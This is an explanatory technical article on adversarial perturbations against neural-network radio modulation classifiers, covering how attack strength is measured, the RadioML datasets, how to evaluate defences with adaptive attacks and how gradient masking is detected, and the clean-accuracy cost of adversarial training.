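# Defending deep radio modulation classifiers against adversarial perturbations

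## Modulation classifiers, adversarial perturbations and how their power is measured

A modulation classifier is a neural network that takes a short window of a received radio signal and outputs the signal's modulation, which is the way the transmitter varied a carrier wave's amplitude, frequency or phase to carry data or speech. If a receiver isn't given the modulation in advance, it has to identify it before it can demodulate the signal. Engineers used to identify modulations by eye, from spectra and waveforms. They later used statistical tests and hand-chosen features, and then neural networks that work directly on the raw samples.

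Deep modulation classifiers, like image classifiers, are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. An attacker can compute a weak signal that changes the classifier's prediction when added to the input, even though random noise of the same power would have little effect. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a QPSK signal that a trained classifier labels as 16-QAM after a small perturbation.

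Regulators and network operators use modulation classifiers to monitor the spectrum. *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes systems that trace a source of interference by its modulation, or detect a fault when a known transmitter's modulation becomes abnormal. A cognitive radio, which adapts its transmissions to other users of the band, can use a classifier to tell licensed users from others. Military and intelligence services use classifiers to interpret intercepted signals.

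Each use gives someone a reason to fool the classifier. An unlicensed transmitter may want to pass for a licensed one to clear a channel for itself, and a transmitter under surveillance may want to avoid tracking or demodulation. In the second case, the classifier's defender is the eavesdropper and the "attacker" is protecting its own communication. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, do not side with either party. They point out that, unlike in image attacks, an intended receiver must still be able to decode the message, so a perturbation fails if it raises that receiver's bit error rate too far.

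### IQ samples and constellations

A receiver shifts the signal down from its carrier frequency and records it as a sequence of IQ samples. Each sample is a pair of numbers, the in-phase part I and the quadrature part Q, which together give the wave's amplitude and phase at one instant. Engineers write the pair as one complex number, I + jQ. A classifier with a window of W samples takes 2W numbers as input, which is 256 for W = 128 and 2,048 for W = 1,024.

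Digital modulations such as PSK and QAM send data as symbols, each of which is one point in the plane of I and Q. A plot of the allowed points is a constellation diagram. For signals scaled to an average power of 1, simple arithmetic gives these positions:

| Modulation | Points | Positions | Bits per symbol | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 2 | ±1 on the I axis | 1 | 2.00 |
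| QPSK | 4 | ±0.707 on each axis | 2 | 1.41 |
| 16-QAM | 16 | ±0.316, ±0.949 on each axis | 4 | 0.63 |
| 64-QAM | 64 | ±0.154, ±0.463, ±0.772, ±1.080 on each axis | 6 | 0.31 |

A received window rarely looks this clean. The transmitter smooths the jumps between symbols with a pulse-shaping filter, so many samples fall between the points. Echoes smear the diagram, a frequency offset between transmitter and receiver rotates it, and noise spreads each point into a cloud. A maximum-likelihood test would be the optimal classifier if the statistics of all these effects were known exactly. They seldom are, and computing the exact likelihood requires too much computation, which is much of the reason for using neural networks.

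### Computing a perturbation

Training adjusts the network's parameters θ until a loss function, a measure of how wrong its answers are, becomes small. The attacker keeps θ fixed and changes the input x instead, so as to make the loss as large as possible for the true modulation y:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\, y,\, \theta)\quad \text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

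The L-infinity norm in this limit is the largest absolute value among the 2W numbers in the perturbation δ. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of those numbers, is also common. With either norm, the limit is meant to keep δ too weak to change the signal's true modulation.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) approximates the maximum in one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every number by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

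$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y, \theta)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In its usual L-infinity form, with step size α,

$$\delta_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x+\delta_k, y, \theta))\big)$$

where the clipping brings back any number that has left the permitted range. PGD needs one backward pass through the network per step, against one in total for FGSM, and normally finds a stronger perturbation. Some authors write PGA, for ascent, since the method climbs the loss.

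Both are white-box attacks when the attacker has the classifier's actual parameters. A real attacker may have to train a substitute network. Adesina and colleagues note that an over-the-air attacker also can't query the victim's classifier directly, and that the channel weakens and rotates whatever the attacker sends. Flowers and colleagues therefore classify attacks by where the perturbation enters. A direct-access attack adds δ at the classifier's input, with no channel in between. A "self-protect" attack adds it at the transmitter, and a "cover" attack sends it from a separate device that isn't synchronised with the signal. Direct access is the least realistic of the three, but it is the right one for a worst-case estimate. If the system has a defence, the maximisation must include that defence too, which makes the attack adaptive.

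### From decibels to norms

Work on images usually states the strength of an attack as ε. That serves badly for radio, where one window may carry far more power than another and the same ε can be negligible in the first and overwhelming in the second. Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021), in *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition*, argue for a limit relative to the signal's power. With $P_s$, $P_n$ and $P_\delta$ for the average power per IQ sample of the signal, the noise and the perturbation, the three ratios in use are

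- signal-to-noise ratio: $\mathrm{SNR} = 10\log_{10}(P_s/P_n)$
- signal-to-perturbation ratio: $\mathrm{SPR} = 10\log_{10}(P_s/P_\delta)$
- perturbation-to-noise ratio: $\mathrm{PNR} = 10\log_{10}(P_\delta/P_n)$

all in decibels. It follows that SPR = SNR − PNR. A lower SPR means a stronger attack. At an SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation with a PNR of −10 dB lies ten times below the noise in power and has an SPR of 20 dB.

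To get from SPR to the L2 norm, divide the decibels by 20 rather than 10, because a norm goes with the square root of energy:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \|x\|_2 \cdot 10^{-\mathrm{SPR}/20}$$

For the L-infinity norm, suppose the attack changes every I and Q value by the full ε, as FGSM does wherever the gradient isn't exactly zero. Each IQ sample of δ then has magnitude ε√2, and δ has L2 norm ε√(2W). A signal with unit power per IQ sample has L2 norm √W, so the required ratio gives ε = 10^(−SPR/20)/√2, whatever the window length. The last column below applies the same reasoning to a 128-sample window whose total energy is 1. All the figures are calculated from these formulas.

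| SPR | Share of signal's energy | Share of signal's L2 norm | ε, unit power per IQ sample | ε, unit energy per 128-sample window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 dB | 0.32% | 5.6% | 0.040 | 0.0035 |
| 20 dB | 1% | 10% | 0.071 | 0.0063 |
| 15 dB | 3.2% | 17.8% | 0.126 | 0.0111 |
| 10 dB | 10% | 31.6% | 0.224 | 0.0198 |

PGD can leave some numbers short of ±ε, which makes the true SPR higher than the table implies and the attack a little weaker than its label. Flowers and colleagues use the same conversion but set the signal's energy per symbol, rather than its power per sample, to 1, so their formula for ε includes the number of samples per symbol. With 8 samples per symbol and an SPR of 20 dB, their ε is 0.025.

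The definition of SNR also matters. In *Large Scale Radio Frequency Signal Classification*, Boegner, Gulati and colleagues (2022) define it for their own dataset as the ratio of energy per symbol to noise density. With 8 samples per symbol and white noise across the sampled band, this ratio is 9 dB higher than the per-sample SNR, so subtracting a per-sample PNR from it gives an SPR that is 9 dB too high.

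### The two RadioML datasets

Most of the evidence on defences comes from two public datasets, which the company DeepSig distributes.

| | RML2016.10a | RML2018.01a |
|---|---|---|
| Modulations | 11 (8 digital, 3 analog) | 24 (19 digital, 5 analog) |
| Window length | 128 IQ samples | 1,024 IQ samples |
| Windows | 220,000 | over 2.5 million |
| SNR | −20 to 18 dB, in steps of 2 dB | −20 to 30 dB, in steps of 2 dB |

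In *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*, O'Shea and West (2016) describe how they made the older dataset. They modulated Shakespeare's text for the digital classes and a podcast episode for the analog ones, passed the signals through a simulated channel with clock errors, fading and noise, and cut out windows at random times. RML2018.01a adds modulations up to 256-QAM. According to DeepSig, it contains over-the-air recordings as well as simulated channel effects.

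O'Shea and West state that they scaled each 128-sample window to unit energy. If so, every window has an L2 norm of 1, and the last column of the conversion table applies. Anyone who relies on this should first sum the squared magnitudes of a few windows in the file, because a small scaling mistake has large effects. For example, if a script divided each window by the sum of its magnitudes instead of the square root of its energy, a constant-amplitude signal would have an L2 norm of 0.088. With an ε of 0.0063, the perturbation would then be slightly stronger than the signal (an SPR of about −1 dB) instead of a hundred times weaker in power. DeepSig's description of RML2018.01a gives the number format but no scale, so measuring the windows is the only safe option for that dataset too.

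The windows also contain noise, which O'Shea and West added before the scaling, so an SPR computed from a stored window compares the perturbation with signal and noise together. This overstates the ratio of modulated signal to perturbation by only 0.07 dB at 18 dB SNR, but by 3 dB at 0 dB SNR and 20 dB at −20 dB SNR. At −20 dB SNR, a perturbation with a nominal SPR of 20 dB is therefore as strong as the modulated signal. Robust accuracy averaged over all SNRs combines attacks of very different strengths relative to the signal.

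The signals themselves also have faults. Maroto and colleagues report that the AM-SSB class of RML2016.10a contains only noise, but *SafeAMC* (Maroto, Bovet and Frossard, 2021), from the same year, attributes the fault to AM-DSB. The first report seems more likely to be right, because RML22, a corrected successor to the dataset, keeps AM-DSB and has no AM-SSB class (*Data-Driven Subsampling in the Presence of an Adversarial Actor*, 2024). Boegner and colleagues add that RML2016.10a uses the same random seed for the channel impairments of every modulation, so a network may learn to undo one common channel instead of learning features of the signals. They also trained two sizes of EfficientNet, a family of image networks, on RML2018.01a. The smaller network overfitted immediately without data augmentation, and the larger did no better than the smaller even with it. They conclude that the data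 are too simple for modern networks.

DeepSig now offers the datasets for "historical and educational usage" and advises researchers to build new ones from real recordings. *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) and *HFEMCNet* (2026) still used both as benchmarks.

### How far an undefended classifier falls

In 2021, Maroto and colleagues measured how much a white-box PGD attack, with 20 steps and an L-infinity limit, reduced the accuracy of a convolutional network called VT_CNN2_BF. They used the two RadioML datasets and one of their own, which has 16 digital modulations and no corruption except noise at 20 dB SNR. The first column of results shows clean accuracy, the share of unattacked signals that the network classified correctly. The other columns show robust accuracy, the same share under attack.

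| Dataset | Clean | 25 dB SPR | 20 dB SPR | 15 dB SPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RML2016.10a | 58.6% | 44.4% | 32.5% | 16.8% |
| RML2018.01a | 45.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| Their own, 20 dB SNR | 100% | 25.8% | 4.8% | 0.4% |

At 20 dB SPR, the classifier for RML2018.01a is barely more accurate than random guessing among 24 modulations, which would be right 4.2% of the time. Clean accuracy is low on the RadioML data because noise obscures the signal in many windows. The third dataset has no such windows, and the network's accuracy there falls from 100% to below the 6.3% expected from random guessing. Adding noise at 20 dB SNR after the attack, to imitate noise on the way to the receiver, raised robust accuracy at 20 dB SPR only from 32.5% to 33.1% on RML2016.10a and from 5.1% to 6.9% on RML2018.01a. In a separate test with FGSM on the cleanest windows of RML2016.10a, ordinary noise needed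 28 dB more energy than the perturbation, about 630 times as much, to cause a similar loss of accuracy.

Some of the loss may be unavoidable. In *SafeAMC*, Maroto and colleagues suspect that at 20 dB SPR the perturbation actually turns 16-QAM into 64-QAM or the reverse, and the constellation table supports this. Moving each 16-QAM point to the nearest 64-QAM point takes a shift of 0.13 to 0.15 on each axis, and an ε of 0.071 covers about half of that, assuming unit power and one sample per symbol. A symbol shifted that far is about equally close to both constellations. This doesn't explain the loss for BPSK and QPSK, whose points lie much farther apart. Maroto and colleagues also found in their first 2021 paper that the perturbations did not push symbols towards the nearest competing constellation. They take this as a sign that the network relied on accidental correlations in its training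 data rather than on the symbols' positions, which a maximum-likelihood test would use.

Researchers have tried several defenses. Adversarial training computes perturbations during training and teaches the network to classify the perturbed signals correctly. Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of a window, each with fresh random noise, and takes a vote. One can then prove that no perturbation below a certain L2 norm changes the result. Detectors look for signs of a perturbation and reject suspect windows instead of classifying them. Denoisers try to remove the perturbation before the signal reaches the classifier. Other designs give the classifier frequency features or cumulants (statistics of the samples' distribution) instead of raw IQ samples. Some combine several different classifiers in one receiver, because a perturbation computed against one may fail against the rest.

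## How to test whether a defence holds

Robust accuracy measured with one attack is only an upper bound. PGD might leave a modulation classifier with 60% robust accuracy where a better attack with the same perturbation power would leave it with 20%. For image classifiers, better attacks have often lowered such bounds sharply. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and broke six completely and one partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) substantially lowered the accuracy of thirteen more, even though the inventors of almost all of them had already tried attacks designed against their own defence.

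Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) compiled a checklist from failures of this kind in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They warn against following it mechanically, because a worthless defence could satisfy every item. Most of the advice comes from work on images, but it applies to windows of IQ samples with small changes.

### State the attacker's knowledge and power

A test starts from a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. The goal is usually to make the classifier output any wrong modulation type. An attacker who wants to pass for a licensed user needs one particular wrong type, which is harder to get.

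Carlini and colleagues adopt Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. The defender can therefore keep secret the random numbers drawn afresh for each window, but not the existence of a filter in front of the classifier.

The power limit needs a norm and an SPR, because ε alone is ambiguous. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025), for example, reports results for ε between 0.025 and 0.1. If the signal has unit power per IQ sample, an L-infinity limit of 0.1 is an SPR of 17 dB. If a 128-sample window has unit energy, the same limit is an SPR of −4 dB, and the perturbation is stronger than the signal. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal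 Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) avoids the problem by computing an L2 limit for each window x:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PNR}\cdot\|x\|_2^2}{\mathrm{SNR}+1}}$$

Here PNR and SNR are plain ratios, not decibels. Dividing the window's energy by SNR + 1 gives the noise energy, so the perturbation has its nominal strength relative to the signal even in very noisy windows.

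### Attack the whole system

Suppose a receiver passes each window through a denoiser and then a classifier. In an oblivious attack, the attacker computes the perturbation against the classifier alone and then tries it on the full chain. In an adaptive attack, the attacker computes the gradient through both the denoiser and the classifier, so each step accounts for what the denoiser will remove. If the receiver also rejects suspicious windows, the attacker's loss function must cover both evading the detector and changing the classifier's output.

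Carlini and colleagues say that a defence must, at a bare minimum, resist an attacker who is unaware of it, and they see no justification for studying only that case. The advice applies beyond images. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) makes the same point about defences for language models, where much academic work had also relied on non-adaptive attacks.

An adaptive attack can still be weak. One of the thirteen defences trained a separate detector for each class and accepted an image only if the predicted class's detector gave it a high score. The inventors' attack fooled the classifier and then raised the scores of all the detectors except the true class's. Only one of those scores mattered, so the attack wasted most of its limited perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time, raised only that class's detector score,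 and kept the best result. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, this cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%, with the detector set to reject 5% of clean images. They consider a loss function good if a higher value always means a more successful attack.

Modulation classifiers have few enough classes that targeting each wrong one in turn is practical. This takes 10 runs of PGD per window on RML2016.10a and 23 on RML2018.01a.

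### Make the attack strong enough

Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on FGSM alone, since many weak defences stop it almost perfectly. For PGD, they recommend doubling the number of steps until the attack's success rate stops rising. The evaluator should also vary the step size and start from several random points within the permitted range; ten or more starts have worked well. On CIFAR-10, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps. Maroto and colleagues used 20 steps, each an eighth of ε, to test modulation classifiers. That was enough to ruin the accuracy of undefended networks, but tests of a defended network would ideally include runs of 40 and 200 steps too.

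More steps don't help if the loss function gives no direction. The usual loss is cross-entropy. With $z_i$ for the network's score for modulation i and $p_i$ for the resulting probability, its gradient with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the network gives the true modulation $y$ a probability $p_y$ close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0. Both terms of the gradient then nearly vanish, and rounding can make them exactly zero. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing the network's predictions. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found such zero gradients in networks trained on voting data and traced them to the limits of floating-point numbers.

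Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, replace cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. A constant that multiplies every score cancels out. On one CIFAR-10 defence, an improved PGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 89.5%. With a version of the new loss that aimed at specific wrong classes, it brought robust accuracy to zero.

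Programming errors in an attack, like a weak attack, can make a defence look stronger than it is. Tramèr and colleagues investigated a defence against which PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with another loss, an unusually wide gap. The inventors' attack code omitted the sign function from the L-infinity update, so the steps were tiny wherever the gradient was small. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) still found unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets in robustness tests. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks existing attack implementations under identical conditions.

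### Gradient masking

A defence masks gradients when successful perturbations still exist but the gradient no longer leads to them. For example, a receiver might round every I and Q value to the nearest 0.05. The rounded value stays constant as the input changes slightly and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD never moves from its starting point. A perturbation of 0.05 still shifts the rounded value by 0.05, so an attacker who finds a successful perturbation without using the gradient can fool the classifier as easily as before.

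Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes of obfuscated gradients. Some defences contain operations, like rounding, that have no useful derivative. Others randomise the input or the network, so a gradient computed for one random draw is wrong for the next. Still others run a long iterative computation, such as repeatedly optimising the input, which makes gradients shrink to nothing or grow without limit.

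Evaluators deal with a non-differentiable step g by running it as it is in the forward pass and substituting a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If g is a denoiser or a rounding step, its output is close to its input, and the identity function will often do:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. Keeping the real g in the forward pass is important, because the attack became much weaker or failed when they replaced it there too.

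For a random defence, the evaluator computes the gradient of the loss for n independent draws of the randomness and follows the average $\bar{g}$, a method called Expectation over Transformation:

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{n}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}^{(1)} + \dots + \nabla_x \mathcal{L}^{(n)}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}^{(k)}$ is the loss under the k-th draw.

One defence randomly switched off neurons, and its inventors tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step, corrected a numerical fault in it, and reduced the defence's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% at an ε of 0.031. Before attacking a randomised defence, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the randomness to one value and attacking that version. If this fails, the attack is probably faulty.

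Thermometer encoding shows how much masking can inflate a result. It replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros that records which of several thresholds the value exceeds. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10. The original results gave reason to doubt this figure, because perturbations copied from a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, lower than the white-box attack did. Athalye and colleagues later attacked the defence using a smooth substitute for the thresholds and reduced accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust.

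### Attacks that need no gradient

A gradient-free attack tries perturbations and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error. Some versions use the class scores, and slower ones use only the predicted class. A transferred attack computes perturbations on a similar network and applies them to the defended one. Carlini and colleagues suggest computing them on an undefended network trained on the same data. Both types should be weaker than a white-box attack, so any window on which either succeeds but the white-box attack fails should be examined.

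*Keep It Real* (2025) used these comparisons on defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. One called Hyperprior did well against gradients computed through the compressor, but failed against gradient-free attacks and substituted gradients. Another, CRDR HR, lost only a little accuracy. The true gradient gave the strongest or nearly the strongest attack on it, as expected without masking. Substituted gradients sometimes did better than the true gradient at the highest power, so evaluators should repeat the comparison at each power level.

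Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no manual settings. Two are versions of an improved PGD that halves the step size when progress stalls, one with cross-entropy and one with the difference of logits ratio. The other two are FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction, and Square Attack, a random search that doesn't use gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Two attacks that each leave 60% robust accuracy may succeed on different images, so together they could leave as little as 20%.

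Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-random models from published defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One of the models used an activation function that keeps only the k largest values in each layer, which breaks up the gradients. FAB left its accuracy at 79.3%, the same as on clean inputs, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%. For random defences, they average the gradient over 20 draws and leave FAB out.

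AutoAttack remains a popular benchmark, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), but Croce and Hein recommend it only as a minimal test. Tramèr and colleagues completely broke two defences that AutoAttack had only partly broken, and they note that it can't be applied directly to systems that reject inputs. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review with its own testing tool, still finds no single procedure for gradient masking that covers non-random defences, random defences, systems with several kinds of input and AI agents. Croce and Hein's formulation for images restricts inputs to between 0 and 1, but many IQ values in radio data are negative, so an evaluator has to change that range before running the attacks.

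### Warning signs and what to report

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients or a faulty attack.

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| FGSM succeeds more often than PGD | PGD can take the same step and then improve on it |
| A gradient-free or transferred attack beats the white-box attack | The white-box attacker has all the same information and more |
| Random noise within the power limit finds errors that PGD missed | PGD should find such errors first |
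| Robust accuracy stays flat, or rises, as the SPR falls | A stronger attacker can always use a weaker perturbation |
| An attack of unlimited power fails on some windows | The attacker could replace the signal altogether |

For the last check, lowering the SPR to about −3 dB under an L2 limit should bring robust accuracy to zero. At that level, an attacker can replace the received window with one of another modulation that the classifier recognises. If the two windows are unrelated and equally strong, the difference between them has twice the energy of either, which is an SPR of −3 dB. Robust accuracy that stays above zero at this SPR means the attack is faulty.

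A defence that shows none of these five signs may still be weak. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the signs as a sufficient test. They argue that defences based on random noise can mask gradients without showing the signs.

Testing against several attacks can also look more thorough than it is if the attacks are similar. *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests a radio defence with FGM (a relative of FGSM), PGD and BIM. Carlini and colleagues describe BIM as nearly identical to PGD except for PGD's random start. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) uses a wider selection on modulation classifiers, consisting of FGSM, PGD, PGD with momentum, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation,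 and a single "universal" perturbation for all signals. The first four all follow gradients, so gradient masking could defeat all of them. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), robust accuracy is also particularly sensitive to an attack's settings and implementation. Reported results should therefore include the attack's norm, number of steps, step size and number of restarts.

Robust accuracy also means little without clean accuracy. If a classifier labels every input BPSK, no perturbation can change its output, but its clean and robust accuracy on the 11 classes of RML2016.10a are both only 9.1%. A useful report gives clean accuracy as well as robust accuracy at several SPRs, preferably for separate ranges of SNR. If the system can abstain, the report should also show how the share of rejected clean windows changes with the rejection threshold.

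### At the classifier's input or through a channel

Maroto and colleagues test modulation classifiers in two settings. The "robustness" setting is a direct-access attack. In the "security" setting, the attacker controls a relay antenna between the transmitter and receiver, and Gaussian noise that the attacker can't predict enters after the perturbation.

Channel noise at 20 dB SNR has the same power as a perturbation at 20 dB SPR, but it barely helped the smaller network. Under a 25 dB attack on RML2016.10a, the noise lowered accuracy from 44.4% to 42.2%. A larger, undefended ResNet gained more. *SafeAMC* reports that its accuracy on RML2018.01a under a 20 dB attack is 17.7% when the attack is applied directly at the input and 25.1% when it passes through the noisy channel.

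That 25.1% isn't a worst case for attacks over a channel, because the perturbation was computed without accounting for noise. An attacker who knows the noise's statistics could average gradients over random draws of it, as evaluators do when testing random defences. In other respects, the simulated channel is easier to attack over than a real one. Flowers and colleagues point out that a real perturbation is also subject to timing and frequency offsets, filters that remove energy outside the signal's band, amplifier distortion and the limited precision of the receiver's converter.

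The input setting is the better basis for comparing defences because it tests the classifier and its defence with nothing else to weaken the attack. The channel setting estimates the danger from one kind of attacker, and its result depends on the channel the evaluator chooses. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026), which attacks neural networks that decode radio messages, makes a similar distinction. It presents its full-knowledge results as a controlled benchmark and doesn't claim that a real attacker would always have perfect synchronisation and channel information.

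### When the perturbation really changes the modulation

No defence can keep robust accuracy high at every SPR, because a strong enough perturbation turns one modulation into another. The closest constellations need the weakest perturbation. An example is 16-QAM and 64-QAM at unit power, with one sample per symbol, no noise, and known amplitude and phase. Moving every 16-QAM symbol to the nearest 64-QAM point shifts half of the coordinates by 0.147 and the other half by 0.131. The average perturbation power, summed over both axes, is 0.147² + 0.131² = 0.0388, which gives an SPR of 14.1 dB. Moving the symbols only halfway takes a quarter of the power, which raises the SPR to 20.1 dB, and leaves each symbol equally far from its original point and the nearest 64-QAM point.

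At 20.1 dB an ideal classifier would still have a clue, since the shifted signal occupies only 16 positions where real 64-QAM would fill 64. The attacker can remove the clue by sending half of the symbols at each level to the next 64-QAM level above and half to the one below. The result is a genuine 64-QAM signal, at a cost of 13.2 dB. If the attacker moves 16-QAM halfway along these paths and moves 64-QAM halfway in the opposite direction, the two signals become identical at 19.2 dB. No classifier can then be right about both. The same calculation gives the following limits for other pairs:

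| Pair | SPR to turn one fully into the other | SPR at which both can be made identical |
|---|---|---|
| BPSK and QPSK | 2.3 dB | 8.3 dB |
| QPSK and 16-QAM | 6.8 dB | 12.8 dB |
| 16-QAM and 64-QAM | 13.2 dB | 19.2 dB |
| 64-QAM and 256-QAM | 19.3 dB | 25.3 dB |

These figures limit the perturbation's average power. An L-infinity attack must allow for the largest single shift, which lowers the limit for 16-QAM and 64-QAM from 19.2 to 18.0 dB. An ideal classifier could therefore still tell the two apart in principle at 20 dB, but with little margin for noise or short windows. Maroto and colleagues found that their network couldn't separate the pair at all after adversarial training at 20 dB. They concluded that no defence could do better than chance on this pair, which is slightly stronger than the calculation supports.

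The limit for 64-QAM and 256-QAM matters more for RML2018.01a, which contains both. Even a 25 dB attack, the weakest that Maroto and colleagues tried, has enough power to make the two indistinguishable under an average-power limit. The same attack is far too weak to make BPSK and QPSK indistinguishable, so confusing those two still counts as a classifier error. In *SafeAMC*, Maroto and colleagues suggest setting a separate SPR for each class according to the modulations it could turn into. Until evaluators agree on such limits, robust accuracy for each modulation is more informative than one average over all of them.

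## Adversarial training and what it costs on clean signals

Adversarial training changes only the network's weights, so the trained classifier is no larger or slower than an undefended one, and it has no separate filter or detector for an attacker to bypass. However, training takes much longer, and the classifier becomes less accurate on clean signals. In experiments by Maroto and colleagues, clean accuracy fell by 8 to 30 percentage points.

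### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over N training windows. Adversarial training instead takes the largest loss that a permitted perturbation can cause in each window, and minimises the average of those:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i,\,\theta)$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. With every δ set to zero, the formula describes ordinary training. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a realistic network, so the training loop approximates it with an attack:

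1. Take a batch of training windows with their true modulations.
2. Keep the parameters θ fixed and run FGSM or PGD against the current network to find a perturbation for each window.
3. Add the perturbations and compute the loss for the true modulations.
4. Update θ by a gradient step that lowers this loss.
5. Repeat with the next batch, and go through the whole training set many times.

Adversarial training is slow, according to Maroto and colleagues, because the network changes with every update, so perturbations computed in one epoch are out of date by the next. K-step PGD adds K backward passes per batch to the usual one, so training takes roughly K + 1 times as long, or eight times as long for seven steps. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 14.68 GPU-hours for 200 epochs with ten-step PGD, using only the windows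 of RML2018.01a at 10 dB SNR.

To save time, engineers usually train with fewer attack steps than they test with. In *SafeAMC*, Maroto and colleagues trained with PGD-7 (seven steps of 0.36ε) and tested with PGD-20 (20 steps of 0.125ε). The steps in each attack add up to about 2.5ε, enough to move an input value from one end of its permitted range to the other, but the test attack recomputes the gradient more often and so follows it more closely.

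Lowering the SPR of the training attack prepares the network for stronger attacks, but it makes more pairs of modulations hard to tell apart, and the network still has to learn to label them differently.

The engineer can mix clean and perturbed signals. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* uses a weighted loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

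with λ between 0 and 1. The min-max objective corresponds to λ = 0, which is what Maroto and colleagues used. Their clean losses therefore show the cost without any clean signals in the loss, and a higher λ might reduce it at the expense of some robustness.

Adversarial training can start from random weights or from a trained classifier. *SafeAMC* describes it as fine-tuning, and Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned an ordinary classifier. Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily save much time, since Liu and colleagues used 200 passes and each took as long as a pass of training from scratch would have.

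### SafeAMC on RML2018.01a

Maroto and colleagues trained VT_CNN2_BF and the larger ResNet on a million windows of RML2018.01a and tested them on most of the rest. Each pair of robust accuracies below lists the result for an attack directly at the classifier's input, then for an attack followed by channel noise at 20 dB SNR.

| Network | Training attack | Clean | 25 dB SPR | 20 dB SPR | 15 dB SPR |
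|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT_CNN2_BF | none | 45.2% | 9.9 / 13.1% | 5.1 / 6.9% | 2.0 / 3.3% |
| VT_CNN2_BF | 20 dB SPR | 37.2% | 29.2 / 30.3% | 25.1 / 26.8% | 13.7 / 15.9% |
| VT_CNN2_BF | 15 dB SPR | 32.4% | 30.4 / 30.8% | 27.8 / 28.8% | 21.4 / 22.7% |
| ResNet | none | 60.8% | 24.6 / 34.1% | 17.7 / 25.1% | 10.6 / 15.4% |
| ResNet | 20 dB SPR | 36.1% | 34.2 / 34.0% | 32.5 / 32.8% | 28.6 / 29.3% |
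| ResNet | 15 dB SPR | 31.2% | 30.5 / 30.1% | 30.0 / 29.6% | 28.1 / 28.1% |

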